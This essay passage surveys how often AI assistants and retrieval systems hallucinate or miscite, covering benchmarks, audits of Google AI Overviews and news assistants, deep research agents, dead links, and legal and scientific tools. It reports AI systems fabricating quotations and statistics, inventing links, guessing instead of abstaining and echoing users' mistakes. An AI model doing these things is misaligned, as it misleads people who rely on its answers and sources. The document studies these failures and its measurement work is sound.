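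A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that rarely gave a wrong answer, had the lowest rate, 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a rate of 59%, had the second-highest accuracy of any model, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

The test's net score combines the two by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This is the same as a penalty of 1, or t = 0.5. Carbon's net score is 54, so if it got A% right, then

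54 = A − 0.11 × (100 − A),

which makes A about 59. The same calculation gives about 65% for Opus 5.5. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have got 22% wrong.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Net score (penalty 1) | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 14 |
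| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 54 | 44 |

The model with the most right answers comes last under both penalties. The last column is only a rough guide, since a model told about the larger penalty might have abstained more. Argon's net score isn't among the top three, so it can't be above 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, Argon therefore got at most about 49% right. A pension office might still be better off with Carbon or even Argon, while someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable.

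Closed-book answers have improved quickly. When the test launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The rise to 54 probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But wider knowledge doesn't always come with less guessing. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

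Even Fable 5.1 failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys this kind of failure and concludes that scaling has raised average performance, but errors persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent facts.

### A larger store or a larger model

Developers can also enlarge the collection that the model searches. Lewis and colleagues used a Wikipedia store of about 2 billion words. A later system, RETRO, had a store of 1.75 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but its developers used the full store only to test how well the model predicted text. For other tasks, such as answering questions, they used a small Wikipedia store.

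*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) was the first study to test a trillion-token store on such tasks, and it varied the sizes of the store, the model and the training text together. Results on several tasks kept improving as the store grew, and on tasks that depend on knowledge, a smaller model with a large store could beat a larger model without one. Adding documents to a store is also cheaper than training a model on them, because it takes far less computing power.

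HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, allows a more recent comparison of size and search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source cited for it doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so the rates measure unsupported claims, not necessarily false ones. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these results:

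| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 79.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet | 65.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Going from the smallest Claude model to the largest lowered the rate by about 20 points, and search lowered it by another 30. For OpenAI's models, going from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2 Thinking lowered the rate by 31 points, while search lowered it by only about 16. GPT-5.2 Thinking also had newer training, so the 31 points probably overstate the effect of size alone. In both families, search still helped the strongest model a good deal.

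The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because a model without search has to recall its sources from memory, and part of the gain comes from having real pages to cite. Newer models have also replaced all the models compared. Still, the remaining 30% shows that search does less well when a lawyer asks a third question about a case than on the short questions of SimpleQA Verified.

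### When lookup makes answers worse

Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA by 7 percentage points. That figure is the difference between a larger gain and a loss, which Mallen and colleagues separated by asking each question with and without a retrieved passage:

| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the passage | 17% | 88% |
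| Right only without the passage | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers, but it also made 10% wrong that had been right from memory. In most of those cases, the search had returned a passage that didn't contain the answer.

Such a passage may be irrelevant, or it may contradict what the model remembers. For example, someone asks who directed a film, and the search returns a page about a remake with the same title. The page names a director, and nothing on it looks wrong. A model that trusts the page over its memory will name the wrong person. (Pages that outsiders have planted on purpose are harder still, because their authors want them to look right.)

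With the right choice each time about whether to use the passage, GPT-3 would have got 24 + 17 + 10 = 51% of questions right. Mallen and colleagues tried to get closer to this with a rule that looked up a subject only if its Wikipedia page had few views, with a separate cut-off for each type of question. The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points better than any system that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, that version had GPT-3 write a background passage from memory before answering.

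With this rule, small models looked up almost everything, while GPT-3 paired with BM25 looked up only 40% of the questions. A larger model has memorized more correct answers that a bad passage could override, so choosing when to search matters more as models grow. Page views are a crude way to choose, though. The office of prime minister gets many page views, and a model that skips the search for that reason will name the previous holder after an election. Testing on PopQA wouldn't reveal this problem, because most of its questions are about facts that don't change, such as where someone was born.

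Incomplete passages cause a different kind of error. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved documents are enough to infer the answer, then marks each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The larger models it tested did well when the documents were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they weren't. Retrieving a passage on the right topic can therefore make things worse, because it can make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know.

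For example, someone who worked in two countries asks the pension office's advisor when they can claim, and search returns a page that gives the age as 67 but doesn't mention the treaty that covers their case. Without the page, the model's confidence in any answer might have been 30%, and it would have abstained. With the page, 67 may have a 60% chance of being right. That is still below a threshold of 75%, so the model should abstain or say that the page doesn't cover people who worked abroad. If it treats a page on the right topic as proof, it will answer "67" and cite the page.

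## Do the cited sources support the answers?

Researchers use two measures to check whether citations like that one hold up. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that their cited sources bear out. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim next to them. Suppose the pension office's advisor writes three sentences:

| Sentence (invented) | Cited pages | Do they support it? |
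|---|---|---|
| "You can claim at 67." | Pension age page, yearly leaflet | Both do |
| "If you wait, you get 5% more for each year." | Page on claiming late | No, it gives no rate |
| "Apply three months before you want to start." | None | |

Only the first sentence is fully supported, so citation recall is 1/3, or 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 2/3, or 67%. A system can raise either number without helping the reader. It can reach 100% precision by citing only the page it is surest of. Attaching ten pages to every sentence will probably raise recall, but it gives the reader far more to check.

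Neither number measures whether the answer is true, because a source can be out of date. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, describes such a case in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu in 2025, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

### Google's AI Overviews

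AI Overviews are the summaries that Google puts above its search results. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, ran 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google in October 2025 and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't completely support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

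Oumi also reports that 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported. The other two figures imply 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.40, or 40%. Rounding can just about explain the difference, since 90.5% × 43.5% is 39.4%. The same arithmetic sorts all the overviews into three groups:

| Calculated from the published figures | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
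| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

So Google's answers became more accurate while the share that a reader could fully check from the links fell by about 14 points.

Full support is a strict standard, because one unsupported aside makes the whole overview fail. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims. Longer overviews are also more likely to fail. If each claim had an 80% chance of support, independently of the others, an overview with two claims would pass 64% of the time and one with four claims 41%. The 80% is invented, but the results are close to the measured pass rates of 63% and 44%, so longer overviews alone could produce much of the decline. Accuracy is a more lenient measure because it covers only the question asked, so an overview rated correct can still contain a false aside.

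Some errors began with poor sources. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the year, a travel blog that was vague about the year, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In other cases the source was good but the model misreported it. Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

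A Google spokesperson told The New York Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on SimpleQA Verified, which Google prefers. That answers the first objection reasonably well, and a wrong reference answer can't affect whether a page supports a claim anyway. Oumi's reply doesn't answer the second objection. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so the 9% error rate is probably too high for everyday searches. The study also didn't test whether people would have learned more from the ordinary search results.

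The support figures may be too low. Google's links usually point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi gave its checker only those passages, with the page titles and addresses. If the next paragraph supported a claim, the checker would have marked the claim unsupported, though a reader who opened the page might well have found the support. Google may also use sources that it doesn't list.

The checker was an AI model, HallOumi++. Oumi tested it by hand on 25 correct overviews and found no false alarms and about 3% missed errors. The sample is small, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%. Even then, about half of the correct answers would lack full support, so false alarms alone can't explain the result. Oumi also benefits when people conclude that AI answers need checking, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi and advertises it in its account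 of the study. The rise between the two rounds is probably more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the method stayed the same.

### Answers about the news

The EBU and the BBC had journalists judge over 3,000 AI answers to news questions, in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and many added questions of their own. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), ahead of accuracy problems (20%). The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no source or described one that nobody could trace, as well as answers whose source didn't support a claim.

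Gemini accounted for more than half of the serious sourcing problems. They appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. Without Gemini, the average falls from 31% to 18%. Despite its much worse sourcing, Gemini was about as accurate as the others. All four assistants had serious accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The rate of problems also varied by topic. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had serious problems with them. Perplexity, for example, made up two quotations about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors and reworded a third.

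The broadcasters added an instruction to every question, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Few ordinary users would write such an instruction, and it may have caused some of the bad citations. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and one of its two citations was the Wikipedia article about Yle. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their reporting.

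The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 BBC answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in the later round. The margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement is more impressive because the BBC had tested paid versions of three assistants in the first round, although the questions and method also changed a little. Serious accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% for Gemini, but ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy.

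The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models tested in mid-2025, so the 45% figure is probably a poor guide to today's assistants.

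An earlier test had even worse results, but it set a different task. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Ordinary Google searches could find every article within the first three results. The AI tools were wrong over 60% of the time, according to Fortune (2025), and Government Technology gives error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some of the publishers had asked AI companies' software to stay off their sites, so a tool that complied might have been unable to find their articles. When the tools couldn't find an article, they generally guessed instead of saying so.

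### Where deep research reports lose their sources

A check of a finished deep research report can't show which agent got a fact wrong. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compared each agent's output only with the material that agent had received. An agent made a mistake if it wrote something that its material didn't support, or if it used a supported fact but lost some or all of the citation. They sampled about 110 to 200 outputs from each agent, on 20 research questions:

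| Outputs with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Searcher: summary of one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher: summary of several pages | 62.0% | | |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter: chapters | | 61.6% | |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The mistake rate of AI-Q's searcher was 3.8% when it copied extracts from a single page and 62.0% when it summarised everything a search had returned. Citation recall for the finished reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

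AI-Q's researcher agent made more than twice as many mistakes as its orchestrator, yet Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing starts from a faulty sentence in the report, tests the orchestrator first, and moves back to an earlier agent only if the orchestrator passes. If the researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops, so it probably undercounts problems that began earlier.

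In about 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q, the statement matched the notes but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the notes had given no source. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited internal note numbers, which are useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit's final errors were worse, since 95% of them were inventions, and it often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a real page that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a common test of report quality, so a good score on that test is little evidence that the citations are sound.

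TrajectoryKit's fabrications may be due to its small model. But Hirsch and colleagues didn't run the same system with different models, so they can't separate the model's effect from the design's.

They tested their two fixes for AI-Q separately, on 50 questions:

| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Orchestrator reads extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
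| Orchestrator told to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither fix noticeably changed the quality of the reports. The standard errors on the recall figures are 3 to 4 points, so the gain in recall could be partly or wholly due to chance. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than those errors suggest, because every version answered the same questions. With either fix, about three in ten claims that needed a source still lacked adequate support.

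### Links to pages that never existed

Some cited links are dead, which leaves no page to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried the links given by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a link was dead, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. If they found one, they assumed the page had existed and since disappeared; otherwise, they counted the link as invented.

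Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. The figure for invented links is less certain, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never saved would count as invented. For four of OpenAI's search models, the archive had no copy of any of the dead pages. Rao and colleagues think those models may have been generating addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

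Together, the two deep research systems invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. The higher rate is due almost entirely to Google's system, which invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's deep research system invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect the system to check.

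On a separate set of expert questions, GPT-5.1 gave more links per answer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (an average of 46 versus about 11), but a higher share of them were dead (8.5% versus 4.2%). The share of dead links also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in answers about mathematics and 17.4% in answers about medicine.

This problem is unusually easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests a link and looks for it in the archive, then let three models use it to check and replace their own citations. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. GPT-5.1's result may be slightly worse than this, because another of their counts still lists 1.8% of its links as probably invented. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected,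 and 7.5% of its final links were bad.

A working link only shows that the page exists, so the program would accept the Wikipedia article about Yle as a source on the pope. It also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors, though most of a sample of these turned out to be live.

### Asking the same question again

An audit usually collects one answer to each question, but the next person to ask may get a different answer with different sources. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research system the same cybersecurity question ten times on one day. They then compared every pair of reports by dividing the number of links that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either:

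overlap = links in both reports / links in either report

The median overlap between two reports' lists of links was just over 0.01, on a scale where identical lists score 1. A typical report had 79 links, so two reports would share about two of them (2/156 ≈ 0.013). The reports were more alike in what they discussed. The median overlap in the people, organisations, products and other things they named was 0.12, or about 35 in common if each report named 162.

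Pykälä and Kaski tested one system with one open-ended question, and they didn't check whether the links supported the reports. Two different pages can support the same claim equally well, so low overlap between the reports' sources isn't necessarily an error. But it limits what anyone can learn from checking a single report, because even if a librarian approves all 79 sources in Monday's report, nearly all the sources in Tuesday's answer to the same question may be new.

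Short answers also vary from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known false claims. But when asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won one.

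Full Fact also found an error that checking the sources alone could miss. It asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and answered 12,210. Both numbers were genuine and the subtraction was correct, but the result included the arrivals on 1 August. A checker that looked for each number in the sources would find the first two and might accept the third as simple arithmetic.

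### How the questions and the judges affect the figures

Two audits of chatbots before the US elections of November 2026 found very different error rates. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search assistants and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). The news agency that reported Forum AI's result didn't give the number of questions or the scoring rules, so readers can't tell which difference between the studies contributes most to the gap.

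The first study's 5.1% is an average over very different cases. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. These figures are more useful than the average to someone asking about a registration deadline. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through an interface for programmers, where some of its protections might have been off. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results.

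Difficult questions help find faults, and reusing them makes progress easier to track. But researchers would need a random sample of ordinary users' questions to estimate how often those users get a bad citation. Outside auditors generally lack the records of user questions that AI companies hold.

Large audits also rely on AI judges, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of citations. When Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports, their AI judge chose the same label 76% of the time. Part of the disagreement arises because the task is hard. The human labellers also disagreed with each other, and a third person settled their disputes.

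A judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, whether or not the source supports the claim. A system with a true citation recall of 95% would then score

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86,

or 86%, while a system with a true recall of 50% would still score 50%. The judge would make the better system look worse than it is and shrink the gap between the two from 45 points to 36. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the judge errs in each direction, but 50 sentences or 25 overviews give only a rough estimate.

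## Are curated collections safer than the open web?

Some of the bad answers described above came from bad pages, such as the travel blog that was vague about when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Developers can avoid such pages by letting the model search only a collection that someone has checked. Tests so far suggest that this nearly eliminates invented sources. It does much less to keep the search from missing good sources or the model from misreading them.

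### What "verified" can mean

Collections described as verified have passed very different checks:

| Kind of check | What someone has checked | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Other researchers judged the paper's methods and reasoning | Reviewers rarely repeat the work, and later papers may contradict it |
| Editorial sign-off | An editor or qualified professional approved the text | The editor may have missed an error, or the text may have aged |
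| Official statistics | An agency collected the figures by a published method | The agency may revise them, and definitions differ between countries |
| Community sourcing rules | Volunteers ask for a published source for each claim | Perhaps nobody compared the claim with the source |
| Date-stamped legal text | The wording matches the law on a given date | The law may have changed, or may not cover the case |

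Even peer-reviewed papers disagree with each other. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, had a literature-search system called PaperQA2 compare the claims in 93 randomly chosen biology papers with the rest of the literature. It flagged an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts confirmed 70% of them. A model that answers from biology papers therefore often has to choose between conflicting claims, and it can't do so by checking whether a claim was published in a journal.

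*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation supports a legal claim only if the source has authority for the place, date and court in question. For example, an authentic, correctly quoted Ohio ruling may not support a claim about Texas law.

### Documents and structured facts

Most curated collections consist of documents, which a model searches in the way described earlier. Others store facts in three parts: a subject, a relation and a value. The museum's entry might be

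(Bob Marley Museum, opened, 1986).

The model looks up a fact by writing a query with one part left blank, which software fills in. The query can be in a formal language, such as SPARQL for Wikidata, or in ordinary words that another program translates. Structured facts are useful for questions that can't be answered from a single page, such as which museums in Jamaica opened before 1990, because software can filter and count the entries.

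A query can still go wrong if the model picks the wrong subject or relation. If it looks up when the house was built instead of what the user asked, it gets a precise, well-sourced year that doesn't answer the question. Entries with only a subject, a relation and a value also leave little room for exceptions. The entry (state pension, claim age, 67) doesn't cover people who worked in two countries unless someone has added a field for that.

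### Scientific papers

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers research questions from 45 million open-access papers. Nature published the work in 2026, according to an announcement by its co-developer, the research institute Ai2 (*Now in Nature*, 2026). The only requirement for inclusion is roughly that a paper be free to read, so the collection includes papers that no reviewer has approved.

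OpenScholar retrieves 100 passages from the collection and adds results from a paper search engine and academic websites. A second model then reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. The system keeps the best ten or so passages, with at most three from one paper, and favours often-cited papers. The language model drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on it, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it checks that claims needing a source have one.

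Asai and colleagues compared several systems on 100 computer science questions. The citation score combines citation recall and precision into one number out of 100.

| System | Correctness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with one search of the collection | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar using GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Small Llama model from memory | 41.9 | 0.0 |
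| Small Llama model with one search of the collection | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar using a specially trained small model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Perplexity Pro (web search) | 40.0 | |

When GPT-4o cited papers from memory, it made up 79% of them in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. The small OpenScholar model made up none, though any system that can cite only the passages it was given should also make up none.

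The rest of the improvement depends heavily on the software around the collection. With the same 45 million papers, the small model's citation score rose from 26 to 48 once it had OpenScholar's training and extra steps. Without the step that scores passages for relevance, the score fell to 28.

Perplexity Pro, the only web search product in the comparison, scored below GPT-4o answering from memory. I wouldn't conclude much from this, because Perplexity Pro ran on different models and 40% of the correctness score depends on qualities like length and expertise.

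Scientists also compared AI answers to 108 questions with answers that other experts had spent about an hour writing. They preferred the AI answers 70% of the time for OpenScholar with GPT-4o, 51% for the small OpenScholar model, and 32% for GPT-4o without search. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', but when the researchers shortened 50 of them to about the same length, the scientists still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists may have judged the writing more than the facts or citations. The scientists also complained that OpenScholar sometimes missed the most representative papers.

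Skarlinski and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse built PaperQA2 and evaluated it on a harder test of search. The test has 248 multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its summary. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science also answered questions from the test. They had about a week and full internet access, and were paid for each right answer.

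| | PaperQA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of questions answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Right, of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |

PaperQA2 did better on the first measure largely because it declined to answer 22% of the questions, while the people must have declined only about 8%, since 67.7 / 73.8 = 0.92. Whether its performance counts as superhuman depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

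Systems that search more openly also miss many relevant papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and the best of three newer ones found 25%. Even 25% is low, although 100% isn't a realistic target because two experts wouldn't cite identical papers.

### Legal research tools

Legal research companies made lawyers unusually strong promises about their AI tools. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions that they had publicly registered beforehand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source for something the source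 didn't support. They classed refusals and correct answers without a citation as incomplete.

| Tool | What it searches | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes and commentary | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes and editors' notes | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Articles by in-house lawyers | 20% | 62% | 17% |

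Practical Law, the tool with the smallest and most carefully edited collection, gave the fewest accurate answers. Its hallucination rate is low mostly because it gave so few complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, 17 / (20 + 17) = 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis. All three tools hallucinated less often overall than GPT-4 did from memory, but direct answers from Westlaw and Practical Law weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

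LexisNexis could defend its hallucination-free promise by saying that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard.

They then compared the wrong answers with the documents that each tool had retrieved. Several causes could contribute to one error:

| Contributing cause | Lexis | Westlaw | Practical Law |
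|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply (wrong place, court or date) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis relied on a source about moral turpitude, which sounds similar but is unrelated. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which is impossible. Practical Law described an abortion standard as current, even though its editors had kept the collection up to date on that point. The three articles it cited, one with "Overturning" in its title, all discuss the ruling that abolished the standard.

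One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made some errors harder to spot. Its editors flag cases that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues found answers that stated a rule from such a case without citing it, and they suspect that the software writes the answer first and then hides citations to flagged cases. If so, the safeguard removed the reader's best clue that the rule was no longer valid.

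The questions were deliberately hard, so the tools' error rate in ordinary legal work may be lower. The tools tested are also old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both companies have since released newer assistants.

### Newer legal tests, including one against the web

In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, ran the closest thing to a direct comparison. For *VLAIR*, its legal research report, it put about 200 questions from law firms to three specialist tools and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

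The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher on the quality of their sources. ChatGPT had better sources on questions that needed the newest material and did better on questions involving several jurisdictions. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, all four systems beat lawyers working without AI by 5 to 9 points.

On this evidence, a curated collection gives a lawyer better citations but not more correct answers. But the sample of tools is a problem, because the three specialists were small companies and Vals let vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Some participants are also Vals customers.

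The big companies' newer tools did badly on a narrower task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states, such as whether a state helps unemployed people start a business while they keep their benefits. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool scored 58%, Lexis+ AI 64% and an ordinary retrieval system 66%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and half of those answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws that existed. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from its questions.

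STARA, a system built for statutes, scored 83%. It keeps each provision with its definitions, cross-references and parent sections, so a search is less likely to return a rule without its exception. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, so another team should repeat the comparison.

Systems can also give unsupported answers when their collection consists entirely of official law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The best system paired GPT-5 with the old BM25 word search. On the data protection law, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so 20% of the answers contained at least one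 such claim.

The search method mattered about as much as the model, and no one could have predicted its effect from the quality of the collection. When Das and colleagues replaced BM25 with semantic search, the share of faulty answers about data protection rose from 20% to 36% for GPT-5 but fell from 31% to 20% for GPT-4.

The randomized trial in *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave law students a retrieval-based legal tool, a reasoning model without retrieval, or no AI. Students with the retrieval tool worked faster and produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while the reasoning model introduced new ones, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026).

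### Medical questions

Asai and colleagues' tests include two sets of biomedical questions with definite answers, and they compare the same models with and without the collection:

| Share of answers correct | From memory | With one search of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model, questions from paper abstracts | 61.5% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, questions from paper abstracts | 65.8% | 75.1% |
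| Small Llama model, checking scientific claims | 66.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o, checking scientific claims | 77.8% | 79.3% |

The smaller model gained more, and with the collection it almost matched GPT-4o. That fits the earlier finding that lookup helps most where memory is weak. GPT-4o gained almost nothing on the second set.

Retrieval can also make a strong model slightly worse. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), Xiong, Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a mix of paper abstracts, textbooks, clinical reference articles and Wikipedia. Retrieval raised its accuracy from about 40% to 71% on questions written from research abstracts, but lowered it by 1 to 3 points on three sets of exam-style questions. GPT-4 had probably already learned most of what medical exams cover, so the extra passages were more likely to distract it than to add useful information.

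Neither study tested open web search on these medical questions, so the results show what a medical collection adds to a model's memory but not whether it works better than web search. Exam questions also include all the relevant facts about the patient, while people asking about their own symptoms often leave some out.

### Wikipedia, Wikidata and public statistics

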